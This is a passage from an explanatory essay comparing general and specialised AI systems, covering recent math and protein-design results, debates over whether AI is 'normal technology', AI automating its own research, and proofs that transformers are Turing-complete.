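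General models have since moved on to research. In November 2026, three computer scientists, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song, published a fast method for finding the cheapest way to connect the points of a network, a problem that had been open for decades. They credited the main ideas to GPT-6.2 Astra, a general model that OpenAI sells to the public, according to Aaronson's blog post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). A month earlier, OpenAI had posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) reports that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, as people do with general models. Outsiders can't yet try it on other kinds of work. The specialised language of 2024 is still used to check results. The Xena Project, a group that promotes computer-checked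 mathematics, found that about 45 per cent of the papers came with proof code that a computer can verify.

### Paid work of many kinds

The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in 2025, covers more fields than a contest, which measures performance in only one. It consists of 240 projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, in fields such as architecture, animation, game design and data analysis. An AI agent receives the client's instructions and files, and human judges decide whether a reasonable client would find its result at least as good as the freelancer's.

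In October 2025, the best agent completed 2.5 per cent of the projects to this standard. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21 per cent for two other leading models. A program built only for architectural drawings could not attempt most of the projects. But clients hire one freelancer for each project, and the freelancer still did better than the general model on nearly six projects in ten.

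### Chess, weather and the shapes of proteins

Specialised systems have kept a large lead in some fields. Stockfish, now rated about 3,600, is far stronger than the version that lost to AlphaZero, partly because its developers have replaced its hand-written rules for judging positions with a small neural network. In August 2025 o3 won a chess tournament for general language models, and Magnus Carlsen, the world's top player, estimated its rating at about 1,200. The two ratings come from different scales, but if they were comparable, o3 would be expected to score about one point in every million games against Stockfish under the usual formula.

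General models have improved a great deal since then, but they still have to write out their reasoning piece by piece, while Stockfish examines tens of millions of positions a second. A general model that can run software can play well more easily by downloading Stockfish.

Weather forecasting shows why some kinds of data suit a specialised system. GraphCast, which DeepMind published in 2023, learned from about four decades of weather records. It takes the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago and predicts the state six hours from now, then repeats the step using its own prediction. It produced a ten-day forecast in under a minute on one TPU, and was more accurate than the best conventional forecast, a physics simulation on a supercomputer, on 90 per cent of 1,380 measures. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which makes that conventional forecast, has run its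 own AI model alongside it since February 2025.

GraphCast describes the atmosphere with about 236 million numbers. A language model producing one number per token, at 1,000 tokens a second, would need almost three days to write a forecast for six hours ahead. A general model can explain a forecast or write the code for a weather model, but it is badly suited to computing the forecast itself.

A protein is a chain of smaller molecules called amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 (2020) predicts the shape from the sequence of amino acids. One of its main clues is which pairs of positions in the chain tend to change together across related species. These pairs probably touch in the folded protein, because a change in one position has to suit the other. *Protein Structure Prediction*, an August 2026 review,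 still treats AlphaFold 2 and its successor AlphaFold 3 as the representative systems for this task. OpenAI, which has a commercial reason to say otherwise, acknowledged in November 2026 that its general models were worse than specialised ones at predicting whole structures.

### Designing a protein with and without specialised tools

OpenAI made that admission while reporting better results on the reverse problem, designing a new protein for a purpose. RFdiffusion, a leading specialised system, starts from random positions and removes the randomness in steps until a plausible shape is left. According to *Designing Protein Structures from Natural Language* (2026), each of its tasks needs its own input format and a separately trained model. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published on 24 November 2026, the GPT-6 models took instructions in ordinary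 language, such as how many spiral sections the protein should have, and designed proteins by reasoning and writing code.

For one small protein, the general model first proposed how it might grip its target. The model then wrote and ran a small specialised program, made for this one job, to explore shapes and amino acids that would support the grip.

The strongest evidence comes from a laboratory test. GPT-6.2 designed shapes for small proteins meant to bind to one of five targets. Specialised models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and selected the candidates, and a partner company made and tested 322 of them. Thirty-five bound to their targets, or 10.9 per cent, with 18 successes for one target and only one for another. 凤凰网's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, points out that RFdiffusion's designers had reported 19 per cent in 2023, also across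 five targets. OpenAI had already said, correctly, that success rates depend heavily on how strictly researchers select the candidates and what they count as binding, but specialised models did the selecting in this test too.

GPT-6.2 did better when it had an existing structure to work from. It redesigned the loops with which small antibodies grip their target, and 128 of 182 versions still bound. In tests by computer alone, OpenAI's models often beat the specialists. oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), a Japanese summary, gives these scores:

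| Task | OpenAI's general models | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|
| Building a protein around a fixed piece | 43.7% | 27.8% (RFdiffusion) |
| Designing a protein with a given overall fold | 18.9% | 17.1% (Proteina) |
| Fitting a small molecule into a protein | 93% | 50% (DiffDock-L) |

The first score came from an unreleased model. GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion on that test. OpenAI also warned that the models may have memorised some of the answers from their training data. Memorisation is a less likely explanation for another result from the same month. Губайловский reports in *Claude и ChatGPT только начали работать с белками и уже бросили вызов* that new versions of Claude predicted the sequences of little-studied bacterial proteins more accurately than specialised networks did.

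Developers have also used ideas from general models to build specialised ones. OpenAI had earlier used the methods of language modelling to build GPT-4b micro, a specialised model for proteins. OpenAI's *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences* reports that the model improved predictably with size and training data, as language models do.

Anthropic instead tried having the general model run the specialised ones. In *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude*, Shanehsazzadeh (2026) gave two Claude models the names of 16 target proteins, a cloud computing budget and one or two days. Claude read about each target, chose where on its surface a new protein should attach, and installed and ran free design programs, including RFdiffusion. It scored the results with other specialised models and delivered 30 ranked designs per target. Two outside laboratories tested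 the designs.

One target gave no usable measurements. Of Claude's 1,320 designs for the other 15, 354 (27 per cent) bound, including at least one for each of 14 targets. In a recent open competition to design binders for one of these proteins, 9 of 245 designs had bound, compared with 28 of Claude's 90. Claude's best design bound the protein more than eleven times as tightly as the competition's winner. Adaptyv Bio, one of the two laboratories, judged Claude at least as good as an expert at running such tools.

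Claude's 27 per cent is well above GPT-6.2's 10.9 per cent, but the targets and definitions of binding differed, so the gap may not be due to the tools alone. One of the Claude models, Mythos Preview, also did better with more time and money per target. When it spent a day and up to $10,000 on a single target, 35.1 per cent of its designs bound, compared with 26.7 per cent when it divided two days and $50,000 among 14 targets.

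People still supplied a good deal of expertise. Claude worked from a prompt of about 16,000 words that included suitable programs and guidance on judging a design, but no answers for any particular target. Only about a third of the prompt was about proteins. The rest was instructions on how Claude should use its budget, divide the work among copies of itself and check results before reporting them. Anthropic's researchers revised these instructions over several trial runs until Claude could keep working for two days.

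## The view that AI is one more step in a long rise of generality

The prompt that let Claude design proteins was long, but nobody had to build a machine for the job, write a new design program or collect training examples. Since Hollerith's tabulators, giving a computer a new task has taken less and less work. Kapoor and Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in their book *AI Snake Oil* (2024) and their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that today's AI continues this trend. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. They see no reason to expect a sudden change when somebody builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do nearly any mental task a person can.

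### The ladder of generality

Kapoor and Narayanan describe progress in computing methods as a ladder. Each rung rests on the ones below it and reduces the effort of getting a computer to do a new task, so the same effort covers more tasks. Suppose a shop wants to sort its customers' complaints into billing, delivery and faulty goods:

| Rung | What the shop has to do | Work it no longer has to do |
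|---|---|---|
| Special-purpose hardware | Pay for a machine that sorts and counts cards, and have clerks read each letter and punch its topic | Sorting and counting by hand |
| Programmable computer | Have a programmer write rules, such as "if the letter contains 'charged', file it under billing" | Building a machine |
| Machine learning | Label several thousand old letters and train a model on them | Writing the rules |
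| Pretrained model, which has already learned from a large body of general text | Show the model a few labelled letters | Labelling thousands of letters and training a model |
| Model trained to follow instructions | Describe the three topics in a sentence | Finding examples |

A customer might write, "Your driver charged at my dog." The programmer's rule files this under billing because it contains the word "charged". The programmer can add an exception, but customers will keep wording their complaints in new ways. A model trained on labelled letters may have learned that "driver" usually goes with delivery, and a pretrained model has also been trained on many sentences about dogs. The shop can also give a policy to a model that follows instructions, such as "if two topics apply, choose the one that cost the customer money". With ordinary machine learning, the shop would have to relabel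 its letters to apply that policy.

Each step towards generality reduced the effort needed from the person with a new task, but much of that work moved to the companies that make computers and models. Suppose labelling letters costs $5,000 per task, and a company spends $50 million on a pretrained model that makes the labelling unnecessary. The model saves its users more than the company spent once they have used it for more than 10,000 tasks. Microprocessor makers also spread their design costs over many customers. A new step towards generality therefore needs a large and varied market as well as a clever idea.

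### Why there would be no line to cross

*Six principles for thinking about AI risk*, an article in the newsletter Understanding AI, quotes the book's main inference: "We don't think AI can be separated into 'general' and 'not general'". Every rung of the ladder is more general than the one below it, so none marks the point where computers became general. In 2024 the two authors considered AGI a serious long-term possibility, but they thought AI was not yet very high on the ladder and did not know how many rungs remained.

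The computer scientist Edward Felten seems to contradict this view in a passage quoted in *The Fallacy of the Almost-General-Purpose Computer*. He wrote that a designer can build either a computer that does everything other computers can or a device that does almost nothing of interest, with "no in-between". Felten was writing about what a machine can compute, while the ladder measures how much work people must do to use it. Every rung from the stored-program computer upwards is universal, so Felten's distinction does not separate most of the rungs from one another.

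In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), an essay in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, Kapoor and Narayanan add that an achievement as momentous as AGI ought to be obvious. Yet when OpenAI released o3 that year, some people thought it was AGI and others saw little improvement. Definitions do not settle whether a system is AGI. In 2018 OpenAI defined AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, but whether a system meets that definition depends partly on what people allow it to do. An AI system cannot replace a medical researcher, however capable it is, if nobody lets it run experiments on patients.

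This shows that nobody will be able to put an exact date on AGI, but not that its effects will be slow. Nobody can name the day Britain became an industrial country either, and how fast it industrialised is a separate question. To argue that AI's effects will be slow, Kapoor and Narayanan need a second argument, about what happens after an invention.

They divide that process into stages, which Narayanan illustrates with software in slides also called *AI as Normal Technology*. Language models are the invention, and an AI code editor is a product based on them. Early adopters use the editor to make simple apps. Much later, people might change their habits so much that everyone has software made just for them.

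Different things limit how fast each stage can go. AlphaZero learned chess in hours because it could play millions of games without harming anyone. Self-driving cars also improved through practice, but this took more than two decades because a mistake on a public road can kill someone. Products can also fail in use after doing well in tests. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do once they suspect sepsis.

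Adoption takes time even when a product works. A survey that Kapoor and Narayanan cite found that 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but that it played a part in only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. Almost a year after ChatGPT's reasoning models came out, fewer than 1 per cent of its users were using them on any given day, Kapoor and Narayanan wrote in a September 2025 guide to their views in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology.

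The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra questioned one of these limits in a debate with Narayanan, published in Asterisk as *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* Narayanan held that AI will often have to learn a job inside real organisations, which is slow. Cotra asked what would happen if models got better at applying what they had learned in data-rich fields to fields with little data. Rising scores on the Remote Labor Index suggest that some of this has since happened. But the index consists of jobs that clients could hand to a stranger with a written brief, so it does not test the many jobs that depend on things nobody in the organisation has written down.

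The stages also matter less for people who want to do harm. In May 2026 the journalist Derek Thompson agreed that AI was affecting jobs slowly, as earlier technologies had, but did not accept that its risks were normal. Kapoor and Narayanan replied that society can build up its defences, though they agreed that an attacker does not have to wait for organisations to change. Their case for slow effects is therefore stronger for jobs and economic growth than for crime and war.

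Kapoor and Narayanan also use "normal" more broadly than the word suggests. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?* cites an interview in which Narayanan describes AI systems that the head of a company could hand most big decisions to. The critic objects that such a system would be AGI, or very close to it. This is a fair criticism of their title, but it doesn't affect their argument about speed, since they count electricity as normal too.

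### Forty years of electric motors

Economists call electricity a general-purpose technology. Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg, who introduced the term in the 1990s, said such a technology spreads through most of the economy, keeps improving, and makes invention in other industries more worthwhile. Those inventions then increase demand for the original technology, which pays for further improvement.

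A general-purpose technology need not be a general-purpose machine. An electric motor, for example, can only turn things. *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence* combines the two ideas when it describes pretrained models as turning AI from an application into a general-purpose technology, since the models are easy to switch between tasks and may spread widely. But the argument that AI continues a long rise of generality is separate from the comparison with electricity. Specialised AI systems could also spread slowly through the whole economy, and a very general model could spread quickly.

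The evidence about electricity comes mainly from *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), by the economic historian Paul David. Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in New York in 1882. By 1899, electric motors still supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories, and they took about twenty more years to reach half.

A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which turned a long shaft below the ceiling. Belts ran from the shaft to the machines, so machines that needed a lot of power had to stand close to the engine. At first, factory owners replaced the engine with one large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts, which saved little. The big gains came when they gave each machine its own motor. They could then arrange the machines in the order of the work and put up lighter, single-storey buildings. They also had to train workers differently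 and give them more freedom to organise their work. These changes were easiest in a new factory, but owners were reluctant to pull down old ones that still made money.

David wrote about dynamos to explain a puzzle about computers. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow had remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. American productivity growth did pick up in the mid-1990s, from about 1.5 per cent a year to nearly 3 per cent, but it fell back about ten years later. The economist Paul Krugman, writing in 2026, agrees that the example of electrification helped economists predict this delayed gain. He thinks they should pay equal attention to how soon the gain faded, and to the long boom after the Second World War, which did not depend on radical new technologies. A delay before a technology raises productivity therefore does not mean that the eventual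 gain will be large.

AI has had little effect on productivity so far. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), the economist Jason Furman estimated that building data centres had raised American GDP by about 0.3 per cent, or about 0.6 per cent including the effect of the stock market boom that came with it. These gains come from spending on AI and owning shares in it, not from using it to do work. Furman called the signs of higher productivity "debatable and not large".

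Kapoor and Narayanan would expect these figures, but the figures are weak evidence for their view, because someone who thinks AI is overrated or who expects a sudden change in 2028 would expect them too. In 1886, four years after Edison's power station opened, no one could have judged from productivity statistics how important electricity would be.

### How large the next step could be

The steps towards generality in the history of computing were very unequal in size. ENIAC's conversion in 1948 cut its longest set-ups from about 120 working hours to three, a fortieth of the time. Labelling 5,000 letters at 20 seconds each would take a shop almost 28 hours, while writing a sentence of instructions for an AI model takes about a minute, less than a thousandth of that. Neither of these last two figures includes the time to check the results, but the two steps still differ greatly in size, and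 the first would not have helped anyone predict the second.

The past therefore sets no limit on the next step. Kapoor and Narayanan partly accept this, since they allow that AI methods may improve suddenly. In their 2025 guide in AI as Normal Technology, they also say that they expect slow effects even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly, so a breakthrough tomorrow should not make readers doubt their view. But the ladder of generality then does little to support their prediction of slow effects, which rests almost entirely on how slowly organisations, laws and habits change.

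### When AI does the programming

At every earlier step, people had to develop the next one themselves. Turing foresaw in 1947 that a computer could take over programming techniques once they became routine, but for decades people still designed the computers, wrote the learning methods and ran the experiments. AI now does a growing part of this work. The biggest difference between AI and electricity is that AI can help design its successors, which a dynamo could not do.

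The change has been fast at the companies that make AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes employees who wrote all their own code until 2023, then copied short pieces from chatbots, and from 2025 used agents that could write and edit whole files. In October 2026, Infobae reported, citing a company filing, that Claude had written more than 90 per cent of Anthropic's code contributions in September. Code contributed per engineer each day was more than 45 times its 2024 level.

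Anthropic also tried to measure AI's role in research, which involves more than writing code. In September 2026 it estimated that Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) covers research tasks that staff gave the company's agents and that would take a person two to four hours. The agents completed an estimated 46 per cent of these without help in October, up from 23 per cent in March. They succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to serve models to users.

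Kapoor and Narayanan answered this objection before most of these figures existed. Understanding AI summarises their argument in the book that programmers have been automating their own work since they stopped writing in binary code. Compilers came before tools such as cloud computing, which lets a programmer set up a new server in a few clicks instead of several hours. AI could not have reached its present state without such tools, and generative AI takes this automation a step further.

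The history of FORTRAN supports this view. In the 47-statement job from 1957, the compiler wrote about 95 per cent of the program, if each statement and each machine instruction counts as one line. Anthropic's 90 per cent is therefore less novel than it sounds. A 45-fold increase in code also does not imply an equal increase in progress.

But a compiler only carries out decisions the programmer has already made. It cannot notice that an experiment has failed and propose another. A compiler can translate its own code, but this produces the same compiler, perhaps running a little faster, and doing it again changes nothing. An AI agent that finds a better way to train models could help to produce a better agent, which might find something the first one missed. The figures from Anthropic and OpenAI describe work no compiler could do, though they do not show this cycle happening without people.

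The Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* (2026) quotes OpenAI's announcement of a coding model that had helped to build itself. The announcement said that many of OpenAI's researchers and engineers described their job as fundamentally different from two months earlier. The factory owners in David's study took decades to reorganise their work around electricity. The AI industry, at least, is reorganising its work around AI much faster.

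### Ninety per cent and a hundred per cent

Even if AI takes over research gradually, the effects may not be gradual. Suppose that a research project consists of steps that people do one after another, and that AI starts doing a share p of the work in almost no time. The project then goes

1 ÷ (1 − p)

times as fast. At 26 per cent, Anthropic's figure for August, this gives a speed-up of at most 1.35. At 50 per cent the project goes twice as fast, at 90 per cent ten times and at 99 per cent a hundred times. The share can rise smoothly while the speed shoots up at the end, because a small amount of remaining human work holds back everything else.

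Understanding AI draws the opposite conclusion and expects smooth acceleration. It suggests that AI development may be so thoroughly automated by the time AGI arrives that AGI has little left to speed up. But if people still do a tenth of the work at that point, the formula implies that AGI could still speed up development a great deal, because removing that tenth would have a larger effect than removing all the rest.

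The suggestion could still be right if the remaining delays have nothing to do with people. A two-month training run takes as long if an AI system wrote the code. If half of a project consists of waiting for computers, AI that did everything else instantly would only double its speed. Kapoor and Narayanan list several such causes of delay, including the cost of computing and the need to collect data from the real world. They also think AI researchers tend to crowd around popular ideas, as when the field neglected neural networks for decades, and automated researchers might do the same.

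Some observers expect the human share to disappear soon anyway. In *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026) thought that a model might train its own successor from start to finish within a year or two. He expected this to happen first with a model well behind the best ones, which cost far more and depend on the hard work of many people. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026) predicted that over a similar period the effective workforce of each leading company would grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands, most of them AI systems. Earlier tools helped a limited number of programmers do more, but if this prediction is right, the number of programmers will itself depend mainly on how many chips a company can buy.

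Helen Toner (2026) recommends that people who expect a sudden change stop talking about AGI and name the milestone they have in mind, such as fully automated AI research. This answers much of Kapoor and Narayanan's complaint that nobody can say what AGI is. They had already written that AGI might arrive long before or long after AI can improve itself without people, and that society needs early warning of such self-improvement.

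Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that even AI that can improve itself would lead quickly to superintelligence or a transformed economy. In their guide in AI as Normal Technology, they argue that the main obstacles to building and using powerful AI lie outside the systems, so AI cannot remove them by improving its own design. A drug trial, for example, takes years because doctors have to see what happens to the patients. Such delays are a good reason to expect medicine to change more slowly than software, but they do not apply to work that AI companies can do on their own computers. In a footnote, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI learns to improve itself.

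## The view that general intelligence is a threshold, as universality was

Kapoor and Narayanan think no line separates general AI from other AI. David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist and a pioneer of quantum computing, thinks there is a sharp one, because computers crossed a similar line. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that when people gradually improve a system for some limited purpose, one more small change sometimes makes its reach unlimited. He calls this the "jump to universality" and expects AGI to arrive through one.

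### Alphabets, numerals and computers

Writing is one of his examples. In a script with one sign per word, scribes had to invent a sign for each new word and teach it to other scribes. Signs for sounds reduced this work. Once a script had a sign for every sound in a language, scribes could write any word in that language, including words coined later.

Numerals also went from limited to unlimited reach. The largest common Roman sign is M, for a thousand, so a million takes a thousand Ms. In the Indian system that most of the world now uses, a digit's value depends on its place, and a million takes seven digits. Deutsch points out that people seldom aimed for unlimited reach. Archimedes devised names for numbers up to 1 followed by 80,000 million million zeros and then stopped, although a small change to his rules would have removed the limit.

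A universal system's reach is unlimited only within its field. Latin letters had no agreed way to record the clicks of Xhosa, a southern African language, until missionaries assigned c, q and x to them. Roman numerals could, strictly speaking, represent ever larger numbers by adding more Ms. The Indian system reduced the effort of writing large numbers, just as the stored program reduced the effort of using machines that were already universal in principle.

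Deutsch adds that every jump to universality happens in a digital system, because long computations need error correction. In a differential analyser, a wheel that turns slightly too far passes its error on to the next wheel. If each of 1,000 steps makes a number 0.1 per cent too large, the result is 2.7 times what it should be. Each component of a digital machine has only a few permitted states, so the machine can restore a weak pulse to full strength before the error spreads. The circuits on EDVAC's mercury tubes were meant to do this.

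The logician Barry Cooper (2015), in *The Machine as Data*, quotes Deutsch's account of the computers of the 1940s. Deutsch wrote that Colossus, Zuse's machine and ENIAC all had the features that universality requires, but "none of them was quite configured for this". ENIAC became universal after the war, when people used it for weather forecasting and work on the hydrogen bomb. Cooper objects that universality "needs to be built in" and does not happen by accident.

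Each is partly right. Zuse never intended the Z3 to be universal, yet Rojas proved that it could be. But ENIAC became easy to move between tasks only because Adele Goldstine and her colleagues planned its conversion, and offices and laboratories needed another sixteen years to settle on one machine design. If general intelligence follows this precedent, a system could cross the threshold in principle without anyone noticing, and the practical effects could take many more years of engineering.

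### People as universal explainers

Deutsch argues from physics that AGI must be possible. In *What is Computation?*, Deutsch (2008) held that the laws of physics allow a single machine to perform every computation that any other physical object can perform. A brain is a physical object, so if he is right about the laws, some program would make an ordinary computer do whatever a brain does, given enough time and memory.

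Computational universality does not explain how to write a generally intelligent program. In Walker's podcast *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, Deutsch told the psychologist Steven Pinker that a universal machine mainly lacks knowledge. People can program it to speak any language, but it comes with almost nothing built in. In his view, universality is therefore necessary for general intelligence but nowhere near sufficient.

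He thinks the missing ability is creating explanations. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, he describes this as guessing why something happens and then criticising the guess. He calls people "universal explainers" because he believes they can explain anything that can be explained. He also believes that our ancestors gained this ability in one jump and that it can't exist in part. In an essay that the Oxford Martin School (2012) published in abridged form, he reasoned that humans have the ability and apes lack it, so it must come from the relatively few genes that differ between them. Programmers might therefore be a single idea away from AGI, though "it will have to be one of the best ideas ever".

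He gave Pinker an example to argue that an explainer has to be universal. Nobody in 1900 who wanted to generate unlimited electricity would have thought to study the uranium atom. A machine that could not think about uranium would never have invented nuclear power, and any other limit on its thoughts would sooner or later block some other solution. This shows that a limited explainer would get stuck on some problems, but it does not show that one could not exist. A machine unable to think about uranium might still have designed a much better steam turbine.

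Deutsch also argues that if all thinking is computation, and human brains can carry out any computation, then people can think anything an AGI can. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), he allowed only two exceptions, speed and memory, and expected technology to equalise both.

### Finite memory and differences of degree

The simplest objection is that the jump to universality never happened, because no real machine has unlimited memory. Deutsch accepts that his own computer only approximates a universal machine, but says that its limits do not affect the job he is using it for. He can also add memory when he needs it. This is a fair answer for computers, because a laptop user who runs out of space can add a disk, but extra storage would not have enabled Kelvin's tide predictor to print a payroll.

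The answer is weaker for minds, because people cannot add memory to their brains in the same way. Einstein reportedly said that he and his pencil were cleverer than he was, and Deutsch relies on the same idea. But following a computation on paper is different from understanding it. A clerk who knows no Chinese could in principle work out by hand what Meta's Llama 3.1 8B would reply to a question in Chinese, and would still know no Chinese afterwards. Each token takes about 16 billion multiplications and additions, so at ten seconds each, working day and night, the clerk would need about 5,000 years per token.

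Two minds with the same repertoire in Deutsch's sense may therefore have very little in common in practice. If a proof makes sense only to someone who can keep 10,000 facts in mind at once, a person who can manage ten may check every line without seeing why it works. Deutsch would add hardware to the person's brain until the whole proof fitted. That might work, but nobody can do it yet, so for now the limit on quantity restricts the person as much as a limit in kind would. AI companies, by contrast, can already buy more chips.

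In *David Deutsch*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel pressed Deutsch on differences between people. More than a fifth of Americans in one literacy survey could not do tasks such as totalling a bank deposit slip, and Patel asked if they could have invented quantum computing. Deutsch said that, brain damage aside, they could learn to if they wanted to enough, because culture holds them back, not hardware. Patel replied that identical twins raised in different families have very similar IQ scores. Deutsch suggested that some unmeasured trait might lead different parents to treat such twins alike.

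Patel also described a cat that climbs onto a counter and jumps at a door handle, though no other cat has shown it how. This looks like a guess followed by a test. Deutsch attributed it to a very sophisticated inborn program that works in new surroundings. He may be right about cats, but the reply makes his theory hard to test. Almost any clever behaviour short of the full human range could be attributed to such a program, and then no behaviour would count as evidence of a partial ability to explain.

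Recent AI adds to this difficulty. In 2012 Deutsch wrote that the field had made "no progress whatever" towards AGI in six decades, and in his book he warned that better imitation of people was not a path to it. Since then GPT-6.2 Astra has supplied the main ideas for the network algorithm of Khanna, Putterman and Song. A method that works, together with the reasons why it must work, is hard to distinguish from a new explanation. AI systems also advanced through partial successes, from school problems to contests to research, which would be surprising if general intelligence were all-or-nothing.

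Deutsch now puts more weight on the choice of problem. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* reports his view that human thinking is "primarily about choosing motivations". When Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked him about a future GPT-8 that solved quantum gravity and could explain why it had picked that problem, Deutsch said this would convince him. The recent mathematics fails that test because people chose the problems. But choosing problems and solving them seem to be separate abilities, and a machine that only solved problems people gave it could still change the world a great deal. Deutsch evidently still has doubts about today's methods, since the University of Oxford's *Technology, Computation and Superintelligence* programme lists a discussion with him in July 2026 on the limitations of language models.

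### From hand axes to the moon

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also think that general intelligence makes an enormous difference, but their argument does not depend on universality. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they divide intelligence into predicting what will happen and steering events towards a chosen outcome. A mind is more general if it can predict and steer in more areas. Humans are much more general than other animals in this sense, but Yudkowsky and Soares do not claim that humans have reached a maximum.

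People who hold this view mainly point to how much humans can do that they did not evolve to do. Natural selection favoured ancestors who made better hand axes, tracked animals and got on with their neighbours. Understanding orbits did not help any of them leave more children, yet their descendants landed on the moon without evolving a part of the brain for rocketry. Chimpanzee brains have much the same parts as human brains, at about a third of the size, so a fairly modest change in the brain must have made a very large difference to what it could do.

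Yudkowsky and Soares infer that training an AI system on enough hard problems may give it abilities that nobody trained it for. Such a system need not share all the weaknesses of human brains, which have slow cells and a size limited by childbirth. They therefore expect it to become much more capable than people, whereas Deutsch expects the two to be roughly equal.

The argument avoids the trouble with finite memory, and AI has since provided some support for it. OpenAI trained GPT-3 only to predict text, but it could also translate. Later models that learned to reason about mathematics and code can design proteins that bind to their targets. The moon landing, however, is weaker evidence for a sudden change than it looks. Deutsch points out that people who could already think made hardly any progress for hundreds of thousands of years, which he blames on cultures that punished new ideas.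 Whatever the reason, people with the kind of brain that made the moon landing possible used stone tools for most of their history, and built spacecraft only after they had developed writing, mathematics and industry.

An AI system would not have to repeat that wait. Its training data already contain much of what people have written down, so it can start from modern technology rather than stone tools. But this knowledge makes it harder to tell how much of a model's range comes from general ability and how much from having read about nearly everything.

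### Whether language models have crossed the computer's line

Researchers have proofs about the older threshold, universality in Turing's sense. Nearly all are about the transformer, which passes its input through a fixed number of layers and then produces one token. In each layer, a mechanism called attention lets each position in the text collect information from earlier positions.

The fixed number of layers is a serious limit if the model has to answer at once. Suppose that five cups, A to E, stand in a row, and the model reads a list of swaps and has to give the final order:

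| Swap | Order afterwards |
|---|---|
| Start | A B C D E |
| First and second | B A C D E |
| Second and fifth | B E C D A |
| First and third | C E B D A |

Each swap changes what the next one does, so a longer list needs a longer chain of reasoning, but the model has the same number of layers however long the list is. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2023 that a transformer that answers immediately and uses numbers of moderate precision can solve only problems that a reasonably sized circuit with a fixed number of layers can solve. Complexity theorists widely believe that no such circuit can follow the cups through lists of every length.

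The difficulty disappears if the model writes out the order after every swap, as in the table. Each new line depends only on the previous line and the next swap, and the text serves as the model's memory. In a second paper, Merrill and Sabharwal proved that transformers can then solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps limited by a fixed power of the input's length. The cups need only one line per swap.

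Jorge Pérez, Javier Marinković and Pablo Barceló proved in 2019 that a transformer with no limit on its output can imitate any Turing machine. At every step, their model outputs the machine's new state, the symbol it prints and the direction the head moves. The model finds the head's position by averaging all the moves so far, then finds the symbol there by looking up what the machine last printed on that square.

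The proof assumes that the averaging uses numbers with unlimited digits. After a million steps, a difference of one square in the head's position changes the average by a millionth. A 16-bit number just above one half can change only in steps of about 0.0005, so a real model could not distinguish the two positions. The proof also assumes that attention can pick out a single position perfectly, whereas real attention takes a weighted mixture of all positions.

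Researchers removed both assumptions in 2025. In *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete*, Qian Li and Yuyi Wang kept the number of weights and the precision fixed. Only the context window, the amount of recent text the model can use, has to grow with the memory the computation needs. Their model treats the text as a queue, reading from the front and adding to the back, much as the Lag system in the earlier experiments did. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete*, by Hongjian Jiang, Michael Hahn and colleagues, showed that transformers can be universal with the kind of attention real models use.

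The queue is slow because the model has to copy out the entire memory for each step of the Turing machine. With a memory of 1,000 squares, a million steps take about a billion tokens. Even at the 17,000 tokens a second that Taalas reported for its chip, this would take more than 16 hours. Li and Wang later found a much faster method, in which the number of tokens per step is only a small power of the memory size. If the power were one third, a memory of 1,000 squares would need around ten tokens per step instead of 1,000.

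So language models have crossed the computer's threshold about as well as the Z3 did. A model that can write and run programs crosses it more easily, since it has an ordinary computer to use. We can't infer from either fact what a model is good at, because Lewandowski and colleagues got even untrained networks across the same threshold. In most of these proofs, the researchers choose weights that make the imitation work. This shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training would find them, let alone that a company's model already has them. Jiang and colleagues came closest to addressing learning. Their construction belongs to a class of transformers that should, in theory, be able to learn a rule from short examples and apply it to longer ones, and they trained some small models to test this.

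Reliability is a further problem. If a model gets each step right 99.9 per cent of the time, it completes 1,000 steps without a mistake 37 per cent of the time, and 10,000 steps about once in 22,000 attempts. A transformer is digital in Deutsch's sense, since it outputs one token at a time, which usually removes small errors inside the network. But a wrong token stays in the text, and the model has to detect it. o3 did its own error correction when it wrote a second, simpler program to check its first one, and for practical work such correction matters far more than a proof of universality.

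### Allowing narrow AI and stopping there

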